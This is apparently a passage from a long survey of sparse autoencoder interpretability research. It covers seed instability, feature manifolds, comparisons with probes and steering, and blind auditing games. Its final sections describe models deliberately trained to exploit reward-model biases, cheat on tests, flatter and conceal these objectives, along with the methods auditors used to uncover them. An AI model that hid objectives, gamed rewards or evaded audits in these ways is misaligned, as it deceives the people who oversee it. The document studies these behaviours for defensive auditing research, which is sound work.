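If SAE dictionaries list a model's features, two dictionaries trained on the same model and data should be similar. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds.

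The pattern held in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and for several SAE designs. The older design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on the latents' total size, was more stable than the newer TopK, even at the same sparsity. OpenAI used TopK to scale SAEs to GPT-4. TopK helped engineers train larger dictionaries, but it also made the dictionaries' contents depend more on chance.

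This result is more pessimistic than the median correlation of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023. The two aren't directly comparable, because the newer result counts matches instead of measuring a typical correlation, and the 2023 dictionaries were much smaller. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break activations down but shouldn't be treated as an exhaustive list of the features a model "truly" uses.

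An informal check on Claude gave a similar result. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-relevant latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary, looked for related ones in the 34-million-latent dictionary, and found matches for only 7. This is one person's count, and it may miss matches where a latent in the smaller dictionary split into several in the larger one. Still, it is reasonable to worry that even if one latent in Claude were exactly what a safety team needed, finding it could depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary.

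Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary lists the model's features, because many different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations about equally well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

### Controls with random parts

Readable latents don't show that a dictionary lists the model's features either. Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights had already suggested this in 2023, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extends the point to transformers in general. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it, and an SAE can pick up on those differences. A high automated score therefore shows that a latent responds to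 something people can describe, but not that the model learned the concept.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a control in which the language model is intact but part of the SAE is random. On a test of detecting concepts from a few latents, SAEs with random parts scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

This is probably because the rest of the SAE still learns. An encoder can learn to detect a concept well even if its paired decoder direction is more or less arbitrary. The latent would then be a decent detector but a poor guide to how the model stores the concept. In 2023, the original model's latents also passed the next-token test, which the shuffled model's latents failed, so these controls don't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless.

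### Features that aren't single directions

Some concepts may not be single directions in a model's activations. The days of the week, for instance, lie roughly on a circle in some models, with Wednesday between Tuesday and Thursday. Researchers call such a curved shape a feature manifold.

An SAE's training penalizes the total strength of its active latents, which favors using many latents to represent a circle. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct every point on the circle, but a point halfway between two of them needs both, at about 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. An extra latent that points straight at it needs a strength of only 1. Each further latent reduces the penalty a little more on some part of the circle. If the circle comes up often enough, those small reductions can lower the training loss more than learning a rare concept would.

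*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how bad this could get. It assumes that an SAE divides its N latents among features so as to minimise total loss. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. When β is small, adding latents to a feature keeps reducing its loss even after it already has many.

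If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all the others were ordinary. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because it used nearly all its other latents on the curved one.

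It is unclear whether real SAEs use many latents to represent a single feature, and Michaud and colleagues give evidence that they don't. In tests on artificial spheres, an SAE could make use of at least 10,000 latents when every point was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature can be weak or strong, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. Real features probably do vary in strength. The team also checked Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B for latents that point in nearly the same direction, as they would if many of them lay on one small curve, and found few.

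*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) later examined curved concepts in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B: ages, temperatures, colours, days and years. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve's shape.

An SAE could represent such a curve neatly in two ways. It could use a small fixed group of latents that are all active together and act as coordinates, or give each stretch of the curve its own latent. The team trained five types of SAE and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. On average, these fell between the two, which the team calls dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than the curve had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. For the curve representing calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that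 fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the disagreement between seeds. There are many equally good ways to cut a curve into pieces, so two SAEs can represent the same shape with different latents. If that is right, the 30% figure understates how much two dictionaries have in common. However, they didn't test how much of the disagreement this explains. Checking latents one at a time would also still be inadequate, because a single piece of a curve may mean little without the others.

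Olah anticipated part of this in July 2024, writing that a curved feature is something like an infinite, continuous collection of ordinary ones. Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt easily, provided that features still add together and grow stronger in a simple way. Steering and detection may adapt easily, but listing features is harder to adapt because someone first has to decide what counts as one entry.

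### Whether a complete list could exist

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, raised the most fundamental objection in 2024. Smith distinguished two claims that researchers often conflate. The weaker claim, which Smith thought the evidence supported well, is that models represent many things as directions. The stronger claim is that models represent everything this way and that each direction has a simple meaning of its own. Only the stronger claim implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model, and a plan to make a model safe by checking every feature depends on that claim.

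Smith doubted that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and nothing determines which a model ought to have. A larger dictionary doesn't resolve this, because an SAE of unlimited size could memorise every activation.

Some of a model's internal variables may also have no meaning that a reader could discover from text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A model might have directions like that. Researchers who judge latents by the texts that activate them would be unable to interpret these directions, however important they were to the model.

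Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith argues that a system can know or pursue something without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched through many possible continuations, but no part of the program need contain the reason for that preference. Many animals act as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though none of them has to represent that goal. If a model's deceptiveness were like this, even a complete list of its features might have no entry for it.

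The same reasoning weakens the inference from London boroughs that features are missing from the dictionary. That inference assumes that Claude's knowledge of a borough is represented by a feature for that borough. If models can hold knowledge in other ways, there may be no features for the 40% of boroughs without a latent. Dictionaries would then be closer to a complete list of features than they look, but an auditor would learn less about the model from such a list.

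This argument is about whether a model could deceive people without representing deception, and it doesn't establish that any current model does. Language models don't run AlphaZero's kind of search, and Smith would have been surprised to find it literally implemented in their weights. A model that lies about a particular fact may well need to represent that fact and what its listener believes. But certifying a model as safe requires ruling out deception without such representations, and a list of features can't do that by itself.

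### What an incomplete list can do

Smith still treated SAEs as potentially useful, because a partial list of features can reveal something worrying in a model, even if it can never show that nothing worrying is there. Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose take a similar position. This defence of SAEs is sound, but it gives up the claim that they can list all of a model's features, which was attractive because a complete list could rule things out.

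Defenders can also point to the features that recur across seeds and across separately trained models. Even 30% of a 131,000-latent dictionary is about 39,000 latents found with both seeds. Those are less likely to be accidents of training, so an auditor could train several dictionaries and give more weight to the latents they share. This would take more compute, and it would make the list more trustworthy but not more complete, since dictionaries trained on the same text will tend to miss the same rare concepts.

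Newer designs are meant to handle latents in groups. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, are designed to learn features at several levels of detail, but they were among the five types in the Llama experiments, where dilution was still the typical result. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents after training. For each pair, they estimated whether the two latents tend to fire together or tend not to, after controlling for how often each fires and for the influence of all the others. In tests on three known curves, this worked better than grouping latents with similar directions.

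Applied to a whole Llama dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without any labels. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The team still calls grouping after the fact "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things at once make the pattern less clear, and the groups can be no better than the latents in them.

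## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

A dictionary that misses most rare concepts can still be useful if it has the right latents for a particular job. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for such a job. The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model is faking good behaviour, they should already make some task easier. It wanted a task defined without reference to interpretability, so that it could compare SAEs fairly with established methods. It chose detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot, which falls under the audit claim.

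### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

A linear probe has the advantage on familiar prompts because it can use the whole activation, while an SAE loses some of it. The team hoped that SAEs would do better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe uses thousands of numbers at once and can learn accidental patterns in its training set, such as a difference in punctuation between harmful and harmless examples. In theory, a probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on concepts like danger or violence, which also matter in new prompts.

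The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, and also added instructions that made a harmful-looking prompt innocent, such as asking only for its word count. This gave 4,046 training examples. The 3,850 test examples came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that sound toxic, and used two jailbreaks and two innocent instructions that were not in the training data. A harmful prompt kept its label even if the jailbreak worked and the model stopped refusing, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting whether the model was about to refuse.

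The ordinary probe, which read one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, classified even the unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly. No single latent matched it, though the best came close in some settings. Probes that combined five or more latents were near perfect on familiar prompts but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones.

The team suspected that its SAEs did poorly because they were trained on web text formatted like user messages, without any of the chat model's replies. It trained new SAEs on real chats and fine-tuned the old ones. Both helped, but the ordinary probe still did better. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference. A probe that used the SAE's reconstruction did slightly worse than one that used the original activation, so the reconstruction error contains some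 of the information needed for the task. Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

The reason for the failure is less clear. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe succeeds by blending many concepts. Or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. One reader suggested that the SAE could have found a concept of harm in Gemma that overlaps with the benchmark's definition but differs from it. The reader thought a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. That would better test whether an SAE describes the model correctly. But a company that wants to catch harmful requests needs to detect harm as people define it, and the ordinary probe was better for that purpose, whichever explanation is right.

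Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a linear probe. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers handle new data better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which might be false however good the SAE is. In hindsight, the DeepMind team had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should do so. Nanda still counted the result against SAEs, because the clear gap between the two methods suggested that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The result was one of several reasons the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

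The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data, a benefit that the scores don't show. Among the latents that best separated the two training sets, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful example was an instruction, while the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, since it might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

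### One hundred and thirteen datasets

Any single task might suit SAEs badly by chance, so testing many tasks is more informative. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

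Each probe's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

The experiment simulates having to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each dataset, the team trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, chose the one that scored best on held-out validation data, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. The change in test AUC measures the benefit of having SAE probes available. Selecting on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data, and concluding that SAEs outperform other methods.

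With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected as much and moved on to conditions where it thought a short list of meaningful latents should help:

- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- unbalanced data, in which one answer made up as little as 5% of the examples
- noisy labels, with up to half of them flipped at random

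The procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in some of these conditions, but on average they didn't meaningfully improve results at any level of difficulty. Validation data with wrong labels is unreliable for choosing a method, so for noisy labels the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe.

In the last condition, the test examples differed in kind from the training ones. The team made changes such as translating the text into other languages or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Anyone who had read the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", would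 have expected it to work in French too.

To test whether misleading latents caused the loss in performance, the team had a language model rank the latents by relevance and then removed the irrelevant ones. On two of the three tasks, this raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost when the data changed. The relevant latents themselves didn't generalize to the new data.

The comparison may have slightly disadvantaged SAEs because it used the layer where the ordinary methods did best. A concept might have a clean latent at some other layer. A poorly chosen layer hurts an ordinary probe less because the probe can combine many weak signals.

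### How an early success turned negative

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had reported wins for SAE probes in some of the same conditions in the first version of this work, which they posted after a two-week sprint. Across more than 60 datasets and a range of training sizes, SAE probes beat the best ordinary method 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. They won on more than 40% of the datasets when 30% of the labels were flipped, and on more than 60% with more noise.

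Those win rates were less impressive than they seemed. With little data, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses. The pair had also picked the dictionary that beat the baselines most often on test data, though they chose the best ordinary method on test data too, so the comparison didn't favour only the SAEs. But a person with a new dataset can't tell beforehand whether it is one of the 27%. The later design took account of this, and the advantage disappeared.

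The reversal on noisy labels is harder to explain. Both versions compared SAE probes with logistic regression, but the paper used more datasets and a dictionary of about 16,000 latents instead of a million. Either change might account for the reversal, as might better tuning of the ordinary probe, which the pair said they hadn't tried hard to optimise for the post.

In another case, a stronger baseline did account for the change. Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which let them detect something that appeared only once. Its baseline used the highest value of each number in the activation, which works poorly because those numbers mean little individually. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used each latent's highest value, their SAE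 probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to focus on, and the win rate dropped to 8.7%.

SAEs did keep one advantage over simpler methods, on a dataset with unreliable labels. CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, contains many doubtful labels. For example, it labels "how many have you given of these books to these people" as acceptable. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text contradicted many such labels. When three large language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the vote contradicted about 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also flagged sentences with wrong labels, so finding the problem didn't require an SAE. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because one fixed latent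 can't learn the labelling mistakes.

### Steering 500 concepts

Steering tests whether a latent's direction affects what the model does, while detection tests only whether the latent fires at the right time. Ideally, an SAE's directions would be compared with the best possible ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) addressed this for one well-understood task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the 2024 study used existing knowledge of the mechanism to build a supervised dictionary, with a direction for each property that matters, and compared SAEs against it. Few tasks are understood well enough for this comparison.

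Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for 500 concepts with their benchmark, AxBench. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma 2 latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 short training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included misleading examples, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

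For steering, the team gave Gemma ordinary instructions and tried to make it include the concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer a separate mark of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which gives low marks more weight than an ordinary average does. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the instruction scores 0.

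The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction to both detect and steer.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
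| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Much of the detection failure comes from bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable latent with a different description. They acknowledged that the automated descriptions were partly responsible. But an auditor who searches a dictionary for "deception" depends on those descriptions, and an auditor with labelled examples could train a probe instead. Counting words did about as well as the better-chosen latents, which suggests that the machine-written test passages were fairly easy to classify.

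SAEs were better at steering than linear probes, which had outperformed them at detection. They did modestly worse than the difference between two averages, which won 58.7% of its match-ups with SAEs, counting each tie as half a win. Prompting won 94.5% of its match-ups with SAEs. It is a demanding comparison because companies train these models to follow instructions, but it is also what anyone who just wants a model to mention a topic would use.

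In *Steering LLMs?*, the 2026 reply, Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen addressed the problem of bad descriptions. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball". After removing latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. With labels from several of the forums, the SAEs' average score was level with LoRA's score on AxBench.

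This shows that SAE latents can steer much better than the original benchmark suggested, but not that they match LoRA, whose score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting remained ahead, and it also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics than on the original concepts, perhaps because the topics were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose which topics to test based on what was in the dictionary, whereas someone with a practical purpose usually has a particular topic in mind and needs a latent for it. They call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

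An SAE's readability is only weakly related to how well it steers a model. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each an automated readability score and an AxBench steering score. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that the more readable of two randomly chosen SAEs steered better about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The correlation was strongest in SAEs with about 50 active latents and absent in those with 500 or more.

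Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token predictions. This raised steering scores by an average of 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the scores no longer correlated with readability. Readability was the main evidence for SAEs in 2023 and 2024, but in this study it was at best a weak guide to usefulness for steering.

### SAEBench and the choice of design

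By 2025 researchers had proposed many new sparse autoencoder designs, usually arguing that they reduced reconstruction error for the same number of active latents. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) tested whether such gains carried over to practical tasks. It compared seven designs at three sizes and many levels of sparsity, all trained on the same data in the same order, so that differences in the scores would come from the designs.

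Several of the tests measure whether an edit changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. In one, the researchers take some of the latents active on "Paris" and replace their values with those on "Tokyo". With a good dictionary, the model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. In another, which tests unlearning, the researchers pick latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. The model should then fail questions about dangerous biology but still answer ordinary ones. Farrell, Lau and Conmy devised this unlearning method in 2024 and found it less effective than existing ways to remove knowledge.

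The designs ranked differently on these tests than on reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and readability improved. However, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs became worse at isolating a single concept. Training the largest possible dictionary might therefore produce a less useful one.

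SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues note that other methods outperform SAEs on several of its tasks. They kept those tasks so that the suite would cover a wide range of criteria. Gemma 2 2B had too little of the relevant knowledge for most of the available unlearning tests to be meaningful, so the unlearning score relies on a single set of questions.

### Where SAEs came out ahead

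The most admired practical success of 2024 was an experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed a gender shortcut from a classifier. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise professions from short biographies, and all the nurses in its training set are women and all the professors are men. It can score perfectly by detecting gender, but will then misclassify male nurses. The usual remedy is to add biographies of male nurses and female professors, but Marks and colleagues assumed that none were available. They identified the latents the classifier relied on, judged which ones were about gender from the texts that activated them, and switched those off, so the classifier had to rely on the rest.

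An ordinary probe can't separate gender from profession without further labels, because the two always go together in that training set. The method also uses parts that a person can read and remove one at a time, which SAEs are supposed to provide. SAEBench includes a version of the task.

Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. This needs no SAE and no access to the model's activations. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked, and became less confident that the SAE method would work on a more complicated shortcut. The argument for the SAE method still holds for shortcuts that don't depend on particular words, but the biographies are no longer good evidence for it.

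The *Sieve* experiment, in which SAE latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions, has a similar weakness, since a program could have checked the output. Its result does fit the others, because Kantamneni and Engels found that SAE probes tended to do better where a single latent could already do the task. A regular expression is a simple, distinctive concept that an SAE can easily capture, and the experiment provided little labelled data for a competing probe. An SAE may well be the better choice under such conditions. "Harmful intent" appears to be a much less simple and distinctive concept, and the audit claim depends mostly on concepts like it.

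### Known concepts and unknown ones

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed record. In the large negative studies, researchers start with a known concept and use the SAE to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. Many other methods can do that, but far fewer can produce a long list of candidate concepts when researchers don't know what to look for.

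Mistakes also matter less in discovery. A latent for protests that fires on only half the headlines about protests is a poor monitor. But it can still lead a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers, and the researcher can then test that idea on all the headlines without using the latent.

Their best evidence is an earlier study by the same five researchers. They trained SAEs on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise whole texts, and selected latents that predicted an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline or which party a member of Congress belonged to. A language model then turned each latent into a hypothesis. Unlike most demonstrations of discovery, the study compared its method with serious alternatives: topic models, word counts, direct prompting and the same procedure without the SAE. The SAE method produced more statistically significant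 hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. The study looked for patterns in text, however, which is a different task from finding out whether a model is dangerous.

Two other examples concern language models more directly. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used a similar method to find fine-grained differences between two versions of the open model OLMo 2. The larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts. Anthropic researchers found that when a model wrote a rhyming couplet, a latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as it finished the first line, which ended in "grab it". The model therefore seemed to plan its rhyme before starting the second line, and experiments that changed its activations supported this. The researchers used transcoders, and Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with another way of finding the plan.

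Kantamneni and colleagues made such a comparison for problems in datasets. An SAE probe using one latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, and that latent responded mainly to punctuation. The machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The team then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without the SAE. The DeepMind team thought this approach would probably have worked on its own question-mark problem too, but doubted it would have noticed the problem without either using an SAE or checking the examples by hand.

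SAEs keep some advantage for exploring data. An ordinary probe reveals only the pattern it relies on most, while an SAE can show several separate patterns, including the second or third most important. Sites like Neuronpedia also supply ready-made descriptions of SAE features, which makes the work quicker. A team can even use SAEs for a small open model to inspect a dataset before training a larger model on it. These are good reasons to use SAEs, but so far they are better evidence that SAEs are convenient than that SAEs find things no other method can.

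The distinction between known and unknown concepts has also become less clear. The Stack Exchange experiments of 2026 showed that SAEs can act on known concepts fairly well once someone has found the right latents, and the study of Java bugs reported success in detecting a known problem. Peng and colleagues had noted that better methods might make SAEs more competitive at such tasks.

### What a strong baseline shows

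When a simple method matches an SAE, people usually conclude that SAEs are less useful than they thought. Marks argues that they should often also conclude that the task was easier than it looked, so the SAE deserves less credit for doing it. By this argument, interpretability research in general also becomes less valuable, because there is one fewer task on which looking inside a model beats not looking.

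Whether a simpler method's success counts against SAEs in particular or against interpretability in general depends on the method. In an exercise where teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs. Marks takes this almost entirely as evidence that people need interpretability less than they thought. When a linear probe reveals that a dataset's labels depend on punctuation, the probe is arguably an interpretability tool itself, so the result mostly favors another interpretability method over SAEs. But in Marks's view, a probe that only sorts prompts into harmful and harmless, without anyone examining its direction, is just a classifier. On that reading, DeepMind's main result counts against interpretability as a whole on this task, and a researcher who switched from SAEs to another way of finding concepts would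 be responding to only part of the evidence.

Marks nevertheless thinks interpretability is useful for more than discovery, and attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. Most of the rest, in Marks's view, comes from cases like the gender shortcut, where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it represents internally as true, or the answer it predicts a human judge will believe. If the two answers match in every available example, labels can't show which kind the model is giving, but someone who can read its internal concepts might be able to tell. One reader doubted that this problem would arise often, because a company willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

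## Blind tests of auditing with a planted problem

Most of the comparisons so far started from a known concept, but an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Researchers simulate this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and to deny it, and other people or AI agents try to find the flaw. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, it can measure how often auditors succeed and whether a particular tool helps them. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists experiment on.

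### The hidden-objectives game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known auditing game in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They based the planted flaw on a real weakness in chatbot training. Companies often score a chatbot's answers with a reward model, which learns to imitate human raters. If the reward model gives high scores to something people don't like, the chatbot can learn to produce it.

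*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic gave its model the objective of exploiting such errors. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 reward-model biases. In the documents, Oxford researchers discover that reward models favour odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Anthropic then trained the model to give answers that exploit most of the biases, holding back a few to test whether the model would also exploit biases it had seen only in the documents. Anthropic also trained the model to conceal the objective.

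*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. SAEs were one of several techniques in the exercise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which latents were active. This is much better evidence than a demonstration like the 2024 one with the forgotten word, where the researchers knew in advance that Claude's answer was false.

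However, the SAE had an advantage because Anthropic had trained it on the flawed model's own activations, including those from the documents used to plant the flaw. An SAE trained on other text might have had no latent for reward-model biases, since the large dictionaries miss many rare concepts.

Anthropic could also learn about the biases from the model's outputs, without any interpretability tool. The bias information appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a text that described the assistant in the third person.

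The main alternative to SAEs, and a good one in Marks's view, was semantic search of the training data, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query even if they share no words with it. An auditor who notices chocolate in a strange recipe could search for passages about AI systems and chocolate and find the documents about reward models. This requires access to the training data, which outside auditors usually lack. Semantic search also suits this flaw unusually well because Anthropic planted the flaw with documents that describe it outright. If a model learned the same habit from millions of ordinary ratings, the training data might contain no such description.

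Each team could play only once, because afterwards it would know what the planted problem was. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the planted problem 13% of the time, and interpretability and semantic search were both key to its success. In one run, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

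Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 75% of the time, so recognising the right answer among the wrong ones may be much of the difficulty. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated both the 13% and 42% figures.

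Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and this time neither trick for getting it to speak in another voice worked. They then tried a public SAE not trained on the planted documents. They added up each latent's activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and one of the top 20 fired wherever the model exploited a bias. It fired on needless decimal places, film recommendations, encouragement to vote, and on the planted documents themselves.

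A blind auditor might have overlooked this latent. In the original Llama, it responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so its description wouldn't have suggested a hidden objective. The researchers already knew what the flaw was and took their prompts from the data used to train it into the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team win one.

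### Asking the model to finish a sentence

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared SAEs with methods that need no access to activations. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word that the model hints at but never says, an instruction written in base64, and the user's gender. They then gave a smaller language model, the auditor, one exchange with the trained model and a rough idea of what kind of secret to look for, and asked it to guess the secret.

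In the SAE condition, the auditor also received the latents that were active in the exchange but rare in ordinary text. This raised its success rate in most settings. Latents taken from the original model, before it had learned the secret, gave little or no help, so the benefit came from changes made by planting the secret. The logit lens also helped. This older technique treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and reads off which next words it makes most likely.

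But when the auditor could question the model directly, a much simpler method called prefilling worked best. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. This revealed the gender and the encoded instruction over 90% of the time. SAEs did worse than prefilling on those two secrets, though better than no tool, and no method worked well on the forbidden word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain the secret for an SAE to find.

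### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench is the broadest comparison of auditing tools. Its 56 models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. The team planted each behaviour with either example chats or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to reveal it.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After investigating, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for each pairing of target and tool.

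The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, had the target continue each one as plain text outside the chat format, and gave the agent all the results. Similar tools based on writing the user's messages and on prefilling reached 53.2% and 51.6%, respectively. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

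SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With the SAE, it saw latents about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. It did better with each of two prompting tools (15 runs) and with activation oracles (14 runs), which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

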